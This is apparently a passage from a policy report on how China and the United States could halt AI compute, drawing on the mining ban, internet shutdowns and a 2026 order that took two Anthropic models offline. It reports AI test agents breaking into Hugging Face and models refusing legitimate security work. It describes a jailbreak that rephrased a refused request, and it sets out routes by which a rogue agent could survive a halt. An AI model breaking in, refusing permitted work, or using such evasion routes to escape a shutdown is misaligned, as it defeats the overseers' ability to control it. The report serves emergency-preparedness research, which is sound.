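In 2025 officials intervened in private firms' chip purchases. In July the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August, according to press reports, officials discouraged Chinese firms from using the H20, especially for government work, and asked companies including Tencent and ByteDance to justify their purchases. In September the regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands and told their suppliers to stop work.

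Beijing did not publish these instructions, and their exact wording matters. A company can still argue that it needs the chips if officials only discourage the purchase, but not if they tell it to cancel its orders. Officials reportedly moved from the first instruction to the second within about a month, which suggests that they were not satisfied with how companies responded to the milder one.

A stronger measure applied to state-funded data centers. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that regulators had ordered those less than 30% complete to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide on projects further along case by case. This is the closest of the reported instructions to a halt, because a chip removed from its server cannot run an AI agent. But few customers would have lost service at unfinished sites, and the operators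 presumably had weeks to comply. Deciding the other projects case by case suggests that officials were reluctant to disrupt data centers that were nearly ready.

Private companies also pushed back. In September 2025, weeks after the guidance on the H20, Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted to buy the chip, according to Reuters. Technology companies reportedly complained that Chinese chips used more electricity for the same work, and several provinces then offered to cut power bills by up to half for data centers using them. With official encouragement, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated technical failures. Companies could also rent Nvidia chips abroad.

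These episodes don't necessarily mean that the companies would resist an emergency halt, because giving up Nvidia chips could put a company behind its rivals for years, while shutting down some servers for an afternoon would do it much less harm. The chip dispute is a better guide to a longer halt. After several weeks, Alibaba might ask for compensation or an exemption for its payment systems, and officials who wanted Chinese AI companies to succeed would have reasons to listen.

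### How unified the party-state is

The exam case fits well with the view of China as a single chain of command, in which the party decides and everyone else obeys. An older school of research instead describes the system as "fragmented authoritarianism", in which ministries and local governments all answer to the party but have their own interests and bargain with each other over policy. A decision made in Beijing may then reach a province late or in a weaker form.

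Wu applies a similar argument to AI, and thinks much of China's apparent centralisation is "aspirational and rhetorical". Local governments experiment with AI policy, and private firms gain influence by supplying the technology. Wu's examples include two court systems. The Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University developed one, which a Hangzhou court uses for simple disputes. A Shenzhen company developed the model behind the other, which that city introduced in 2024 to assist judges. Wu argues that companies can also exploit gaps between regulators, even though the state keeps overall control.

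Wu finds a similar division in the United States, where states lead on AI regulation and the federal government has a limited role. A single data center may fall under its own state's land law, Delaware company law and New York contract law. Wu argues that in both countries the technology industry increasingly regulates itself and shapes how central and local authorities deal with each other.

The two kinds of fragmentation would affect a halt differently. An American state has constitutional powers and can sue if it thinks Washington has exceeded its authority. As Wu notes, China has no developed constitutional law separating central and local power, so the division rests on informal relations between officials. A Chinese province could delay, but it could hardly claim a legal right to refuse. Wu also focuses mainly on how governments make and apply rules, a process that takes years and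 allows bargaining that an emergency would leave no time for.

Bartley argues that the party's treatment of strategic technologies as a matter of national security increasingly challenges the fragmented view. As Beijing takes vertical control of AI development, local governments and private firms come under pressure to align with its goals. He still calls the result a hybrid, with tension between central coordination and local autonomy. The chip guidance fits this description, since central regulators issued instructions and provinces offered electricity discounts.

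Which view is right probably depends on the kind of data center. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent deal directly with central regulators, who could reach all three with a few phone calls. But China also has hundreds of local data centers, finished or planned, many of them promoted by city and provincial governments. Officials there may know that a site has been running with few customers or with chips it wasn't supposed to have. Reporting a rogue agent could expose their own mistakes, so they would have a reason to investigate quietly before reporting it.

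This can go wrong, as it did at the start of the Covid-19 epidemic, when local officials in Wuhan played down the outbreak for weeks. In late January 2020 the city's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television that a local government could release information only after receiving authorisation. The decision to seal off the city of 11 million people took weeks, but officials began to carry it out within hours of announcing it. At about 2 a.m. on 23 January, they announced that at 10 a.m. they would suspend public transport and close the airport and railway stations to departing passengers.

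## Past shutdowns ordered by the Chinese state

The Chinese state has shut off computing or communications on a large scale twice, and possibly a third time. In 2021 officials ordered the country's cryptocurrency mines to close, which is the closest precedent for an emergency compute halt. From July 2009 to May 2010 they cut off Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, from the internet. On 20 August 2025 China's border filters broke encrypted web connections with the rest of the world for about 74 minutes, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. Power companies and carriers acted within hours or days once they had clear instructions, but a large part of the mining continued in secret.

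| Episode | Who decided | Who carried it out | Speed | Reach | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining ban, 2021 | A State Council committee, then the provinces | Local governments and power companies | Four weeks until Sichuan's order, then two days to close 26 sites | Perhaps half of the mining | Small, off-grid and protected mines |
| Xinjiang, 2009–10 | Regional authorities | Telecom carriers | Hours for the main networks, weeks for the rest | About 7 million internet users | Dial-up, satellite and exempted institutions |
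| Encrypted web traffic, 2025 | Unknown | An unidentified filtering device | Unknown | Cross-border connections on one port | Traffic on the other ports tested |

### Closing the mines

A bitcoin mine is a building full of machines that repeatedly guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The owner of the first machine to find it earns new bitcoins. Miners measure the number of guesses per second, called the hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a quintillion guesses.

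Electricity is the main cost of mining, so Chinese miners settled where power was cheap, especially in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan. Many called their sites blockchain data centers or cloud companies, and some local governments gave them tax breaks and discounted power. In April 2021 China had 46% of the world's hashrate, down from 75% in September 2019, according to Cambridge figures reported by Fortune (2021).

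On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee on financial stability promised to crack down on bitcoin mining and trading, and left the provinces to work out how. Within days Inner Mongolia proposed tough penalties for companies involved, soon after opening a platform where the public could report mines (Carbon Brief, *China Briefing, 27 May 2021*, 2021). Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan also announced crackdowns or partial bans.

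Sichuan issued its order on Friday 18 June, and CoinDesk's *Sichuan Becomes Latest Chinese Province to Order Bitcoin Miner Shutdown* translates it in full. State Grid's Sichuan branch had already inspected its customers and reported 26 companies in 15 counties as suspected miners. Local governments, with help from State Grid and a provincial energy company, had to shut them down by Sunday. Sichuan's planning commission would monitor the electricity use and report daily. The order also required power companies, "without any discount", to search their other customers, cut off any mines they found and report by 25 June.

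Power to the Sichuan mines reportedly went off at midnight on the Sunday (Hong Kong Free Press, *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining*, 2021), so the power companies seem to have met the deadline. Miners in the city of Ya'an had even less time, as they had received a notice to switch off on the Thursday night, before the provincial order appeared.

State ownership of the grid clearly helped, because one company both knew who the suspects were and could disconnect them. But State Grid had listed them before the two days began, and the province acted four weeks after the central committee's promise. Nobody treated bitcoin mining as an emergency, so the four weeks are weak evidence of how fast Beijing could decide in one. The two days are better evidence of how fast the state could act, but only for sites it already knows about.

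Beijing's detailed rules came after the main closures. Eleven central bodies signed a notice on 3 September and published it three weeks later. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that the notice banned new mines and that Beijing would judge local governments partly on whether they enforced the ban. Existing mines were to close in an orderly way and pay an extra 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour until they did. Sichuan set its surcharge at 2 yuan, more than double the normal commercial price. The province had probably not shut every mine in June, since it still needed a surcharge in the autumn.

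### What the Cambridge index recorded

The most quoted figures for the ban's effect come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's mining map. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines many miners' guesses and shares out the rewards. The pool can see the IP addresses of the machines that connect to it. A few pools use these addresses to work out how much of their hashrate comes from each country, and send Cambridge only the country totals.

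Cambridge then assumes that the rest of the world's miners are spread across countries in the same way as those in its sample. The sample covered 32–38% of the world's hashrate and came mostly from pools that used to have their headquarters in China, according to the index's methodology page.

China's recorded Bitcoin hashrate fell to zero in July and August 2021. In September it rose to 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the world total, and in January 2022, when the data end, China's share was 21.11%. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), both the fall and the recovery were probably less abrupt than they look.

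Cambridge's estimate of zero mining in China in July 2021 probably overstates the ban's success. Miners can use a virtual private network or another proxy to make their machines appear to be in a different country, and those who kept mining after the ban had more reason to do so than before. Cambridge's map credited Germany with 3.06% of the world's mining and Ireland with 1.97%, although its researchers know of no significant mines in either. Before the ban, one mining pool's data also placed implausibly many machines in Zhejiang province, and Cambridge spread them over other provinces.

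September's jump is also misleading. Finding or building hidden sites for so many machines would probably take more than a month. Cambridge thinks many miners had kept working behind foreign proxies, then grew more confident and switched to Chinese ones. Switching made financial sense because distant connections are slower, and a miner who reports a solution too late loses the reward. If Cambridge is right, most of the jump came from machines that had been running in China all summer.

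The world's total hashrate is a partial check, because analysts infer it from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, without needing to know where miners are. It fell to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, nine days after Sichuan's order. By 21 December it was back at 193.64 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. The fall was therefore about 70%, far more than China's recorded 46% share in April. Single-day readings are noisy, and Cambridge may have undercounted China's share, but a fall this large means that a great many machines stopped in June.

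The same data allow a rough estimate of the ban's reach. Cambridge's figures for the United States imply a world total of about 149 EH/s in January 2021. If the total was similar in April, China's 46% share was about 69 EH/s. China's 30.47 EH/s in September would then be 44% of its April level, and its roughly 40 EH/s in January 2022 would be 58%. So the ban may have stopped a little over half of China's mining by September, but only about 40% by January. Its reach would be smaller if some miners were still using foreign proxies, though pools with Chinese roots may attract more Chinese miners than other pools do.

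### The mines that survived

Many of the surviving mines were small, scattered and off the grid, according to Cambridge. A small hydropower station could supply a mine directly, so State Grid had no switch to cut the mine's power and no meter to detect it.

Other mines had protection from local officials. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, backed a company that planned to house half a million servers in what the city called "supercomputing" data centers. The city promised land, resources and political support without mentioning cryptocurrency, according to The Block (2021). The company eventually ran about 160,000 mining machines. Prosecutors said Xiao hid the machines by having departments falsify statistical reports and reclassify the electricity use (VOI, *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison*).

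A local state media report quoted by Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, said the company used a tenth of the city's electricity. If officials could mislabel a load that large, the reliability of electricity records depends on the people who keep them. In August 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for taking bribes and abusing his power, according to Caixin Global's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023).

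Some state-owned organisations also mined cryptocurrency. Investigators in Jiangsu province traced about 4,500 IP addresses linked to illegal mining, and about a fifth belonged to public institutions, according to Fortune (2021). The machines used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 11 megawatts. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reported that in November 2021 the NDRC promised to focus its crackdown on industrial mining and on state-owned bodies that mined.

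A year after the ban, officials in Shanghai were still looking for cryptocurrency mining in ordinary data centers. A 2022 notice from the city's economic and planning authorities told data-center operators to check their own sites and their customers. Each operator had to stop any mining it found and, by 25 June, sign a pledge not to mine. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. Officials would have had less need to ask the operators if they had been able to see what the machines were computing.

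Mining in China continues. The mining company Luxor estimated that China had 13.8% of the world's hashrate in the third quarter of 2025 and slightly more in the fourth, which would make it third behind the United States and Russia (cited in TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly*, 2025). Luxor's data do not show where in China the machines are, though industry sources mention Xinjiang.

Observers who looked only at the world's total hashrate overestimated an apparent shutdown of Bitcoin miners in Xinjiang in December 2025 about fivefold. After reports of renewed scrutiny there, an industry figure named Kong said that the total had dropped by about 100 EH/s and estimated that at least 400,000 machines in China had stopped. From this, Blockspace's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* estimated that 1.3 to 1.63 gigawatts had gone offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China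 Crackdown* (2025) then checked individual mining pools and found the steepest falls at those serving North America, where cold weather had raised power prices. It put the Chinese effect at about 20 EH/s.

### Cutting off Xinjiang

On 5 July 2009 security forces suppressed a Uyghur demonstration in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and ethnic riots killed nearly 200 people. The authorities then cut the region's internet access, text messages and international calls. They claimed that agitators had used the web to stir up the violence (McDonald, 2010, *China says Internet fully restored in Xinjiang*). An official of the regional legislature later added that people had used it afterwards to spread false reports, according to the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China. The authorities imposed the shutdown to control unrest, not because they considered any computer dangerous.

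Accounts differ slightly on whether the cut began within hours of the riots or by the end of the next day. According to an internet user's account summarised in Global Voices Advox's *China* (2010), China Telecom's network stopped first, at midnight on 6 July, followed by China Mobile, China Unicom and the universities' network. A network for scientific institutions lasted until 9 July, and a basic form of mobile web access until mid-August. International calls became difficult on 7 July and stopped in August, except from booths at telecom offices.

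The carriers could isolate most of a region very quickly, but some of the remaining routes took weeks to close and others never closed. Some residents used old 56-kilobit modems to dial internet providers in other provinces, switching to a new number when the authorities blocked one. Others paid for satellite links. Financial and transport companies kept their internal networks, and the police and other government bodies stayed online.

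These gaps mattered little for controlling unrest because few people could use them, but an AI agent might need only one. Smuggling out a model's weights this way would be hard, because copying 100 gigabytes at 56 kilobits per second would take about five and a half months. However, sending a short instruction to a copy outside the region would take less than a second. The exemptions would be a greater problem, since a bank's private network might be fast enough to carry the weights.

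Websites hosted inside Xinjiang remained available there throughout the 2009 shutdown. If officials isolated Guizhou in the same way, an AI agent running in two data centers in the province could still move between them. To prevent this, the carriers would also have to cut the lines inside the province, which they did not do in Xinjiang.

The authorities kept Xinjiang largely offline for ten months in 2009 and 2010. Rafal Rohozinski of the OpenNet Initiative, which monitors internet restrictions, said that earlier shutdowns in former Soviet countries had lasted "hours or days at most", according to Jamaica Observer's *What Internet?* (2010). Two state news sites came back on 28 December 2009 and text messaging on 17 January 2010, according to the blog Far West China. The regional party committee and government restored full access on 14 May 2010. The Diplomat's *How China Dismantled the Uyghur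 Internet* (2014) reports that at least 80% of Uyghur-run websites had disappeared by then.

The 2009 shutdown in Xinjiang is the best evidence that the Chinese state can keep a region offline for months despite the cost to businesses. But Xinjiang was then a poor region with few large data centers. Officials might find it harder to leave Guizhou offline for that long because companies across China now keep data there.

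### Seventy-four minutes in August 2025

China's Great Firewall filters internet traffic crossing the country's borders. It can break a connection by sending a forged message that makes a computer treat the connection as closed. From about 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time on 20 August 2025, it did this to every connection on port 443, the numbered channel most encrypted web pages use.

Mingshi Wu (2025) published the measurements on GFW Report, a site for research on the firewall, in *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*. Tests from a rented Tencent server in Beijing and from several places abroad showed that the blocking worked in both directions. When a computer in China contacted a foreign server, its opening message triggered the forged replies, but when a foreign computer contacted China, they came only after the Chinese server answered. Other common ports,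 such as 22, 80 and 8443, kept working.

Wu then tried to identify the equipment from the small patterns that each type of firewall device leaves in the messages it forges. Known devices of a similar kind send three identical messages, but in August the numbers in two of the fields rose by one with each message. After the blocking ended, Wu sent test traffic along what was probably the same route, and none of the replies matched the August pattern. The cause was therefore either a new device or a known one in a new or misconfigured state. The event ended before researchers could finish scanning all the ports.

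The cause is not clear from the measurements. Ground News' *China’s Great Firewall Mysteriously Severed Connection to the World for an Hour*, a summary of press coverage, mentions researchers and engineers who believe it was a large-scale test of an upgraded firewall. The unfamiliar equipment and the timing, after midnight when few people in China would be working, both support that view. A faulty setting on a new device would fit the evidence just as well. An order to isolate the country seems less likely, because officials who wanted that would probably have blocked the other ports too.

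If the block was a test or an order, China can break most web traffic across its whole border with equipment already in place. If it was a fault, the same equipment can cut off the country by mistake, and a forged or mistaken halt order could do similar damage. Either way, the block would not have contained a capable AI agent, which could have used another port, and it would not have affected traffic between data centers inside China.

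People abroad noticed the block while it was under way, and users reported it early enough for Wu to measure it. A foreign government could therefore detect a network cut of this size almost immediately. It would still need the incident channel, or another contact in Beijing, to learn whether it was seeing a halt, a test or an equipment failure.

### From mining machines to AI clusters

The mining ban stopped computers from running, whereas the exam-period suspensions of AI features left the chips working. But mining machines differ from AI clusters, so the ban makes halting AI compute look easier than it would be in some respects and harder in others.

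A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox, draws roughly 3 kilowatts and works independently of the others, so an owner could divide a closed mine among a dozen sheds and lose very little. A large AI training run could not be scattered in the same way because its chips have to work together. The mining ban's reach of about half therefore probably underestimates what Beijing could achieve against a training run. A finished model, however, could run on smuggled AI chips in an unregistered server room, which would be about as hard to find as a hidden mine.

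Cutting the power was also easier at the mines. Their owners had little reason to pay for backup generators, since an interruption cost them only lost earnings. An AI data center with its own generators could keep running after the same order from State Grid, unless the operator also turned them off.

Large AI data centers are easier for officials to find than most cryptocurrency mines were, because MIIT already monitors computing nationwide and companies generally want customers to know where their sites are. Finding a particular program inside a data center is harder. Jiangsu's investigators could trace mining because miners normally connect to pools to earn money. An AI agent need not contact any known address, and its work might look like any other customer's. Shanghai relied on pledges, which suggests that its officials could not readily tell customers' workloads apart, even for something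 as repetitive as mining.

The NDRC said cryptocurrency mining used a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy, so closing a whole site did almost no harm to the country. Ordering an AI cluster offline would interrupt projects that the same agency promotes and disrupt customers who rent machines there. Officials would probably demand stronger evidence first, and might exempt more customers, as they did in Xinjiang.

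AI also has more political protection than cryptocurrency mining had. Fuzhou's party chief, Xiao, hid the mines of one favoured company even though mining had few defenders in Beijing. AI data centers have support in both Beijing and the provinces, and no one has had to disguise them. Xiao's life sentence may deter officials from hiding a dangerous system, but it came two years after the ban. It might equally deter someone from admitting to one.

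The mining ban also moved compute out of China. Kazakhstan's share of global mining reached 18.10% in August 2021, and the American hashrate rose from 26.18 EH/s in June 2021 to 70.97 EH/s in January 2022, partly because Chinese miners shipped their machines abroad. If China halted its own AI clusters and the United States did not, a copy of an AI agent could keep running on American servers without any hardware being shipped.

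State Grid's list of 26 suspected mines would be the hardest part of the Sichuan operation to repeat against the agent that has rented servers at Zhangbei. The company could compile that list because a mine uses a great deal of electricity at a steady rate. One customer's program in an Alibaba data center would hardly change the site's meter readings, so State Grid would have to learn from Alibaba which building to disconnect.

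## The June 2026 order that took two American models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening, less than five hours after the order arrived. The shutdown is better evidence of how fast a private company can act than China's exam suspensions, because companies had weeks to prepare for those. But Anthropic had resisted an informal request earlier that day, and it only had to switch off a service it controlled.

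Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws.

### The order and the deadline

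| 2026, US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, morning | Officials press Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | By telephone, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
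| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Reports agree that the deadline was 90 minutes but not on when it began. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who described a 1 p.m. call in which the government cited a national security threat without explaining it. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, also place the deadline before the letter. The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from the letter, but it drew partly on Axios and may have confused the call with the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives 5:21 p.m. as the time of the letter and mentions no deadline.

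Anthropic missed the 90-minute deadline whether it was counted from the call, which put it at 2:30 p.m., or from the letter, which put it at 6:51 p.m. The company spent part of the evening arguing over the order. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of a call between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. When Amodei said the order meant that Anthropic couldn't have the model out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point." It is therefore unclear how much of the delay was due to engineering work and how much to negotiation.

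The government took longer to reach its decision than Anthropic took to carry it out. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays a Reuters report, describes about a day of talks involving Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The warning reached them partly by chance. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' finding to White House officials during a scheduled call on another subject, and they told him to raise it with Bessent.

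### An export licence used to stop a service

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg printed the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, although Perez describes the directive as unpublished. Anthropic would need a licence to export either model to any country or "foreign person", and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Because export rules also cover foreign nationals inside the United States, the requirement applied to many of Anthropic's foreign employees.

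One department could issue the letter by itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that the rules did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Skipping their review saves time in an emergency, but it removes people who might notice a mistake.

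The legal basis was weak in places. According to the Harvard essay, the department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from everywhere. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. A larger problem is that users of Fable 5 receive its answers, not the model itself, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could argue that a rival might train a copy of the model on many of its answers, a method called distillation. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because the rule on foreign nationals exempts compiled software, even though an engineer can recover some of the original code from it.

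*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is somewhat more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the legal framework "facially plausible" and thinks it fits best if the controlled item is the model's weights. But a control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, since the weights never leave the servers. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

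Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Another company, Legion Legaltech, filed the lawsuit described in the Harvard essay on 23 June. thezvi thinks Anthropic would plausibly have won in court, but that suing would mostly have ended the chance of a political settlement. If other companies reason the same way, the threat of litigation may slow an American halt less than one would expect from the law.

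### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request, and thezvi quotes her description of the test. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to "fix this code", it did, and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work.

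Anthropic later repeated the test on other models and reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

Officials described a much more serious problem. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says researchers from the center later agreed that both its original and its improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

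Anthropic's comparison is persuasive about what the Amazon researchers obtained, but it does not settle whether a more determined attacker could have used the same trick to reach the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. Thezvi proposed an experiment that could settle this, using real, unpatched software that Mythos 5 can break into and weaker models cannot. It would test whether someone using the trick on Fable 5 does better than someone using the weaker models. Running it properly might have taken days, and officials who believed that attackers could already use the trick had a reason not to wait.

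Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. No company can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set out in law.

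### Eighteen days offline

The order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, thezvi reports. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, but its staff were foreign nationals under the letter. He also quotes reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British people and companies and that Washington refused. One administration official called an exemption even for a close ally "completely illogical". This seems a poor precedent for a joint emergency response, in which foreign specialists may need to examine the dangerous model.

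The companies using Mythos 5 to repair their software lost access to it too. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the companies could continue with weaker tools. An order to stop a dangerous model may deprive defenders of it when they need it, especially if attackers have their own copy.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming work. DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster notice of serious jailbreaks.

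Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily someone could find the technique. An agreed scale could give officials part of the threshold for action that Somani and colleagues found missing. But it would measure only what people can make a model do, so it would not cover a loss of control, in which the model acts by itself.

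### Calls for a standard

Rozenshtein's main criticism is that nobody had said what would justify such an order. He describes a "standardless export letter" resting on disputed facts and personal conflicts. He argues that if Washington means to switch advanced models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Days before the order, Amodei had similarly asked for the government to have the power to block models that independent assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

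The order prompted suspicions of favouritism. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from military contracts earlier in the year, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the exclusion had been right. Officials told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos. That could be a reason to treat Anthropic differently, but without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could check the claim. In a real emergency, a company that thinks an order is political might spend the first hours disputing it.

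On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick about the order's legal authority, technical evaluation and review process, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

Five Democratic senators followed with a longer letter, which MeriTalk dates to 3 August. Sen. Mark Warner's office, in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published the text the next day. The senators supported action against dangerous models but objected to deciding each case privately. They put nine requests to the administration and wanted a response within 30 days. Among other things, they asked:

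- what standards decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict;
- which agencies and officials make the decision;
- how a company can present technical evidence or appeal, including in an emergency;
- how the administration tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk.

The senators also warned that customers who fear sudden interruptions may switch to Chinese models. They wrote that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though the rise may have had other causes. In an example more relevant to emergencies, they wrote that the company OpenAI's models broke into in July had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too many of its requests.

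Kessler had already answered some of this at the July hearing. He expected the government to write more rules on releasing advanced models, and pointed to the voluntary framework in the president's June executive order. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework. The threat seems credible after June and might make the next company comply sooner, but it does little to help a company judge whether a particular order is justified.

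### What kept running

Anthropic is a cooperative company by most measures, yet it kept Fable 5 online through the morning's talks and the 1 p.m. call. It complied only after receiving a written order that threatened penalties. Didi also went ahead with its share sale in 2021 after regulators reportedly suggested that it wait. A government in either country may lose hours if it relies on phone calls. If Anthropic had also ignored the order, the threatened penalties could not have stopped the models that night.

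Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offered the model through their clouds, did not have to decide whether to halt it. A halt aimed at the clouds would require each provider to act, including some with less to fear from Washington than Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Withdrawing the models probably stopped very few chips, and nobody had to disconnect a building from the grid or the internet. Anthropic kept its other models running, and the machines that had served Fable 5 could presumably serve those instead. The licence requirement still allowed American employees to use the two models internally and Anthropic to train a successor in an American data center.

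The weights also stayed where they were. If an AI agent had already copied them to another company's servers, the copy would have kept working after users lost access to Fable 5 at 10 p.m.

Customers everywhere could see that Fable 5 was unavailable, so a foreign government could have confirmed the withdrawal within minutes by trying to use the model, but it had no way to see whether Anthropic was still running it in its own data centers.

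## Voluntary coordination in the United States

American companies can stop AI compute without an order, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did, in some cases for weeks. Each was stopping its own work, so no other firm had to agree. Companies did worse when a danger spread from one to another. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not work out that the agents were its own until nine days after the height of the attack.

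### How companies warn each other

An information sharing and analysis center is a non-profit through which companies in one industry warn each other about cyberattacks. The banking, electricity, telecom and technology industries each have one. If Amazon found a rogue AI agent on its servers, it could send the technology center the internet addresses the agent had used, and Google and Microsoft could search their own machines for copies. But the center could not force them to search or to suspend an account. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar center for AI.

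A 2015 law protected companies from lawsuits over sharing such warnings, but Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in late 2025. The law never covered disconnecting a customer, which is a riskier step.

The companies' main federal partner is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. In 2021 CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which its staff plan responses with cloud companies, carriers and security firms. After two exercises on AI incidents, the collaborative published a playbook in January 2025. It sets out what a company should report about a cyber incident involving AI, and how CISA will pass the report to others at risk. Reporting is voluntary, and the playbook covers information sharing but does not explain how several cloud companies could stop an AI agent at the same time.

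CISA would also have fewer people to make the calls. At a House hearing on 18 November, Representative James Walkinshaw said the agency had lost much of its staff and budget as attacks increased (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that new technology, which he didn't name, let the agency do its job anyway.

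Two years earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had gone further, recommending a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular drills, auditors inside AI companies and a clear division of work among agencies. In its loss-of-control scenario, employees worried about a new model don't know whom in government to contact.

### Utilities and their largest customers

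Some data centers already cut their electricity use on request. Under an interruptible contract, a large customer pays less and agrees to reduce its load when the utility asks. Texas requires some large new sites to install equipment for this. In August 2025, Google agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to postpone some AI work when electricity is short. In a test in Phoenix that year, software from Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by a quarter for three hours.

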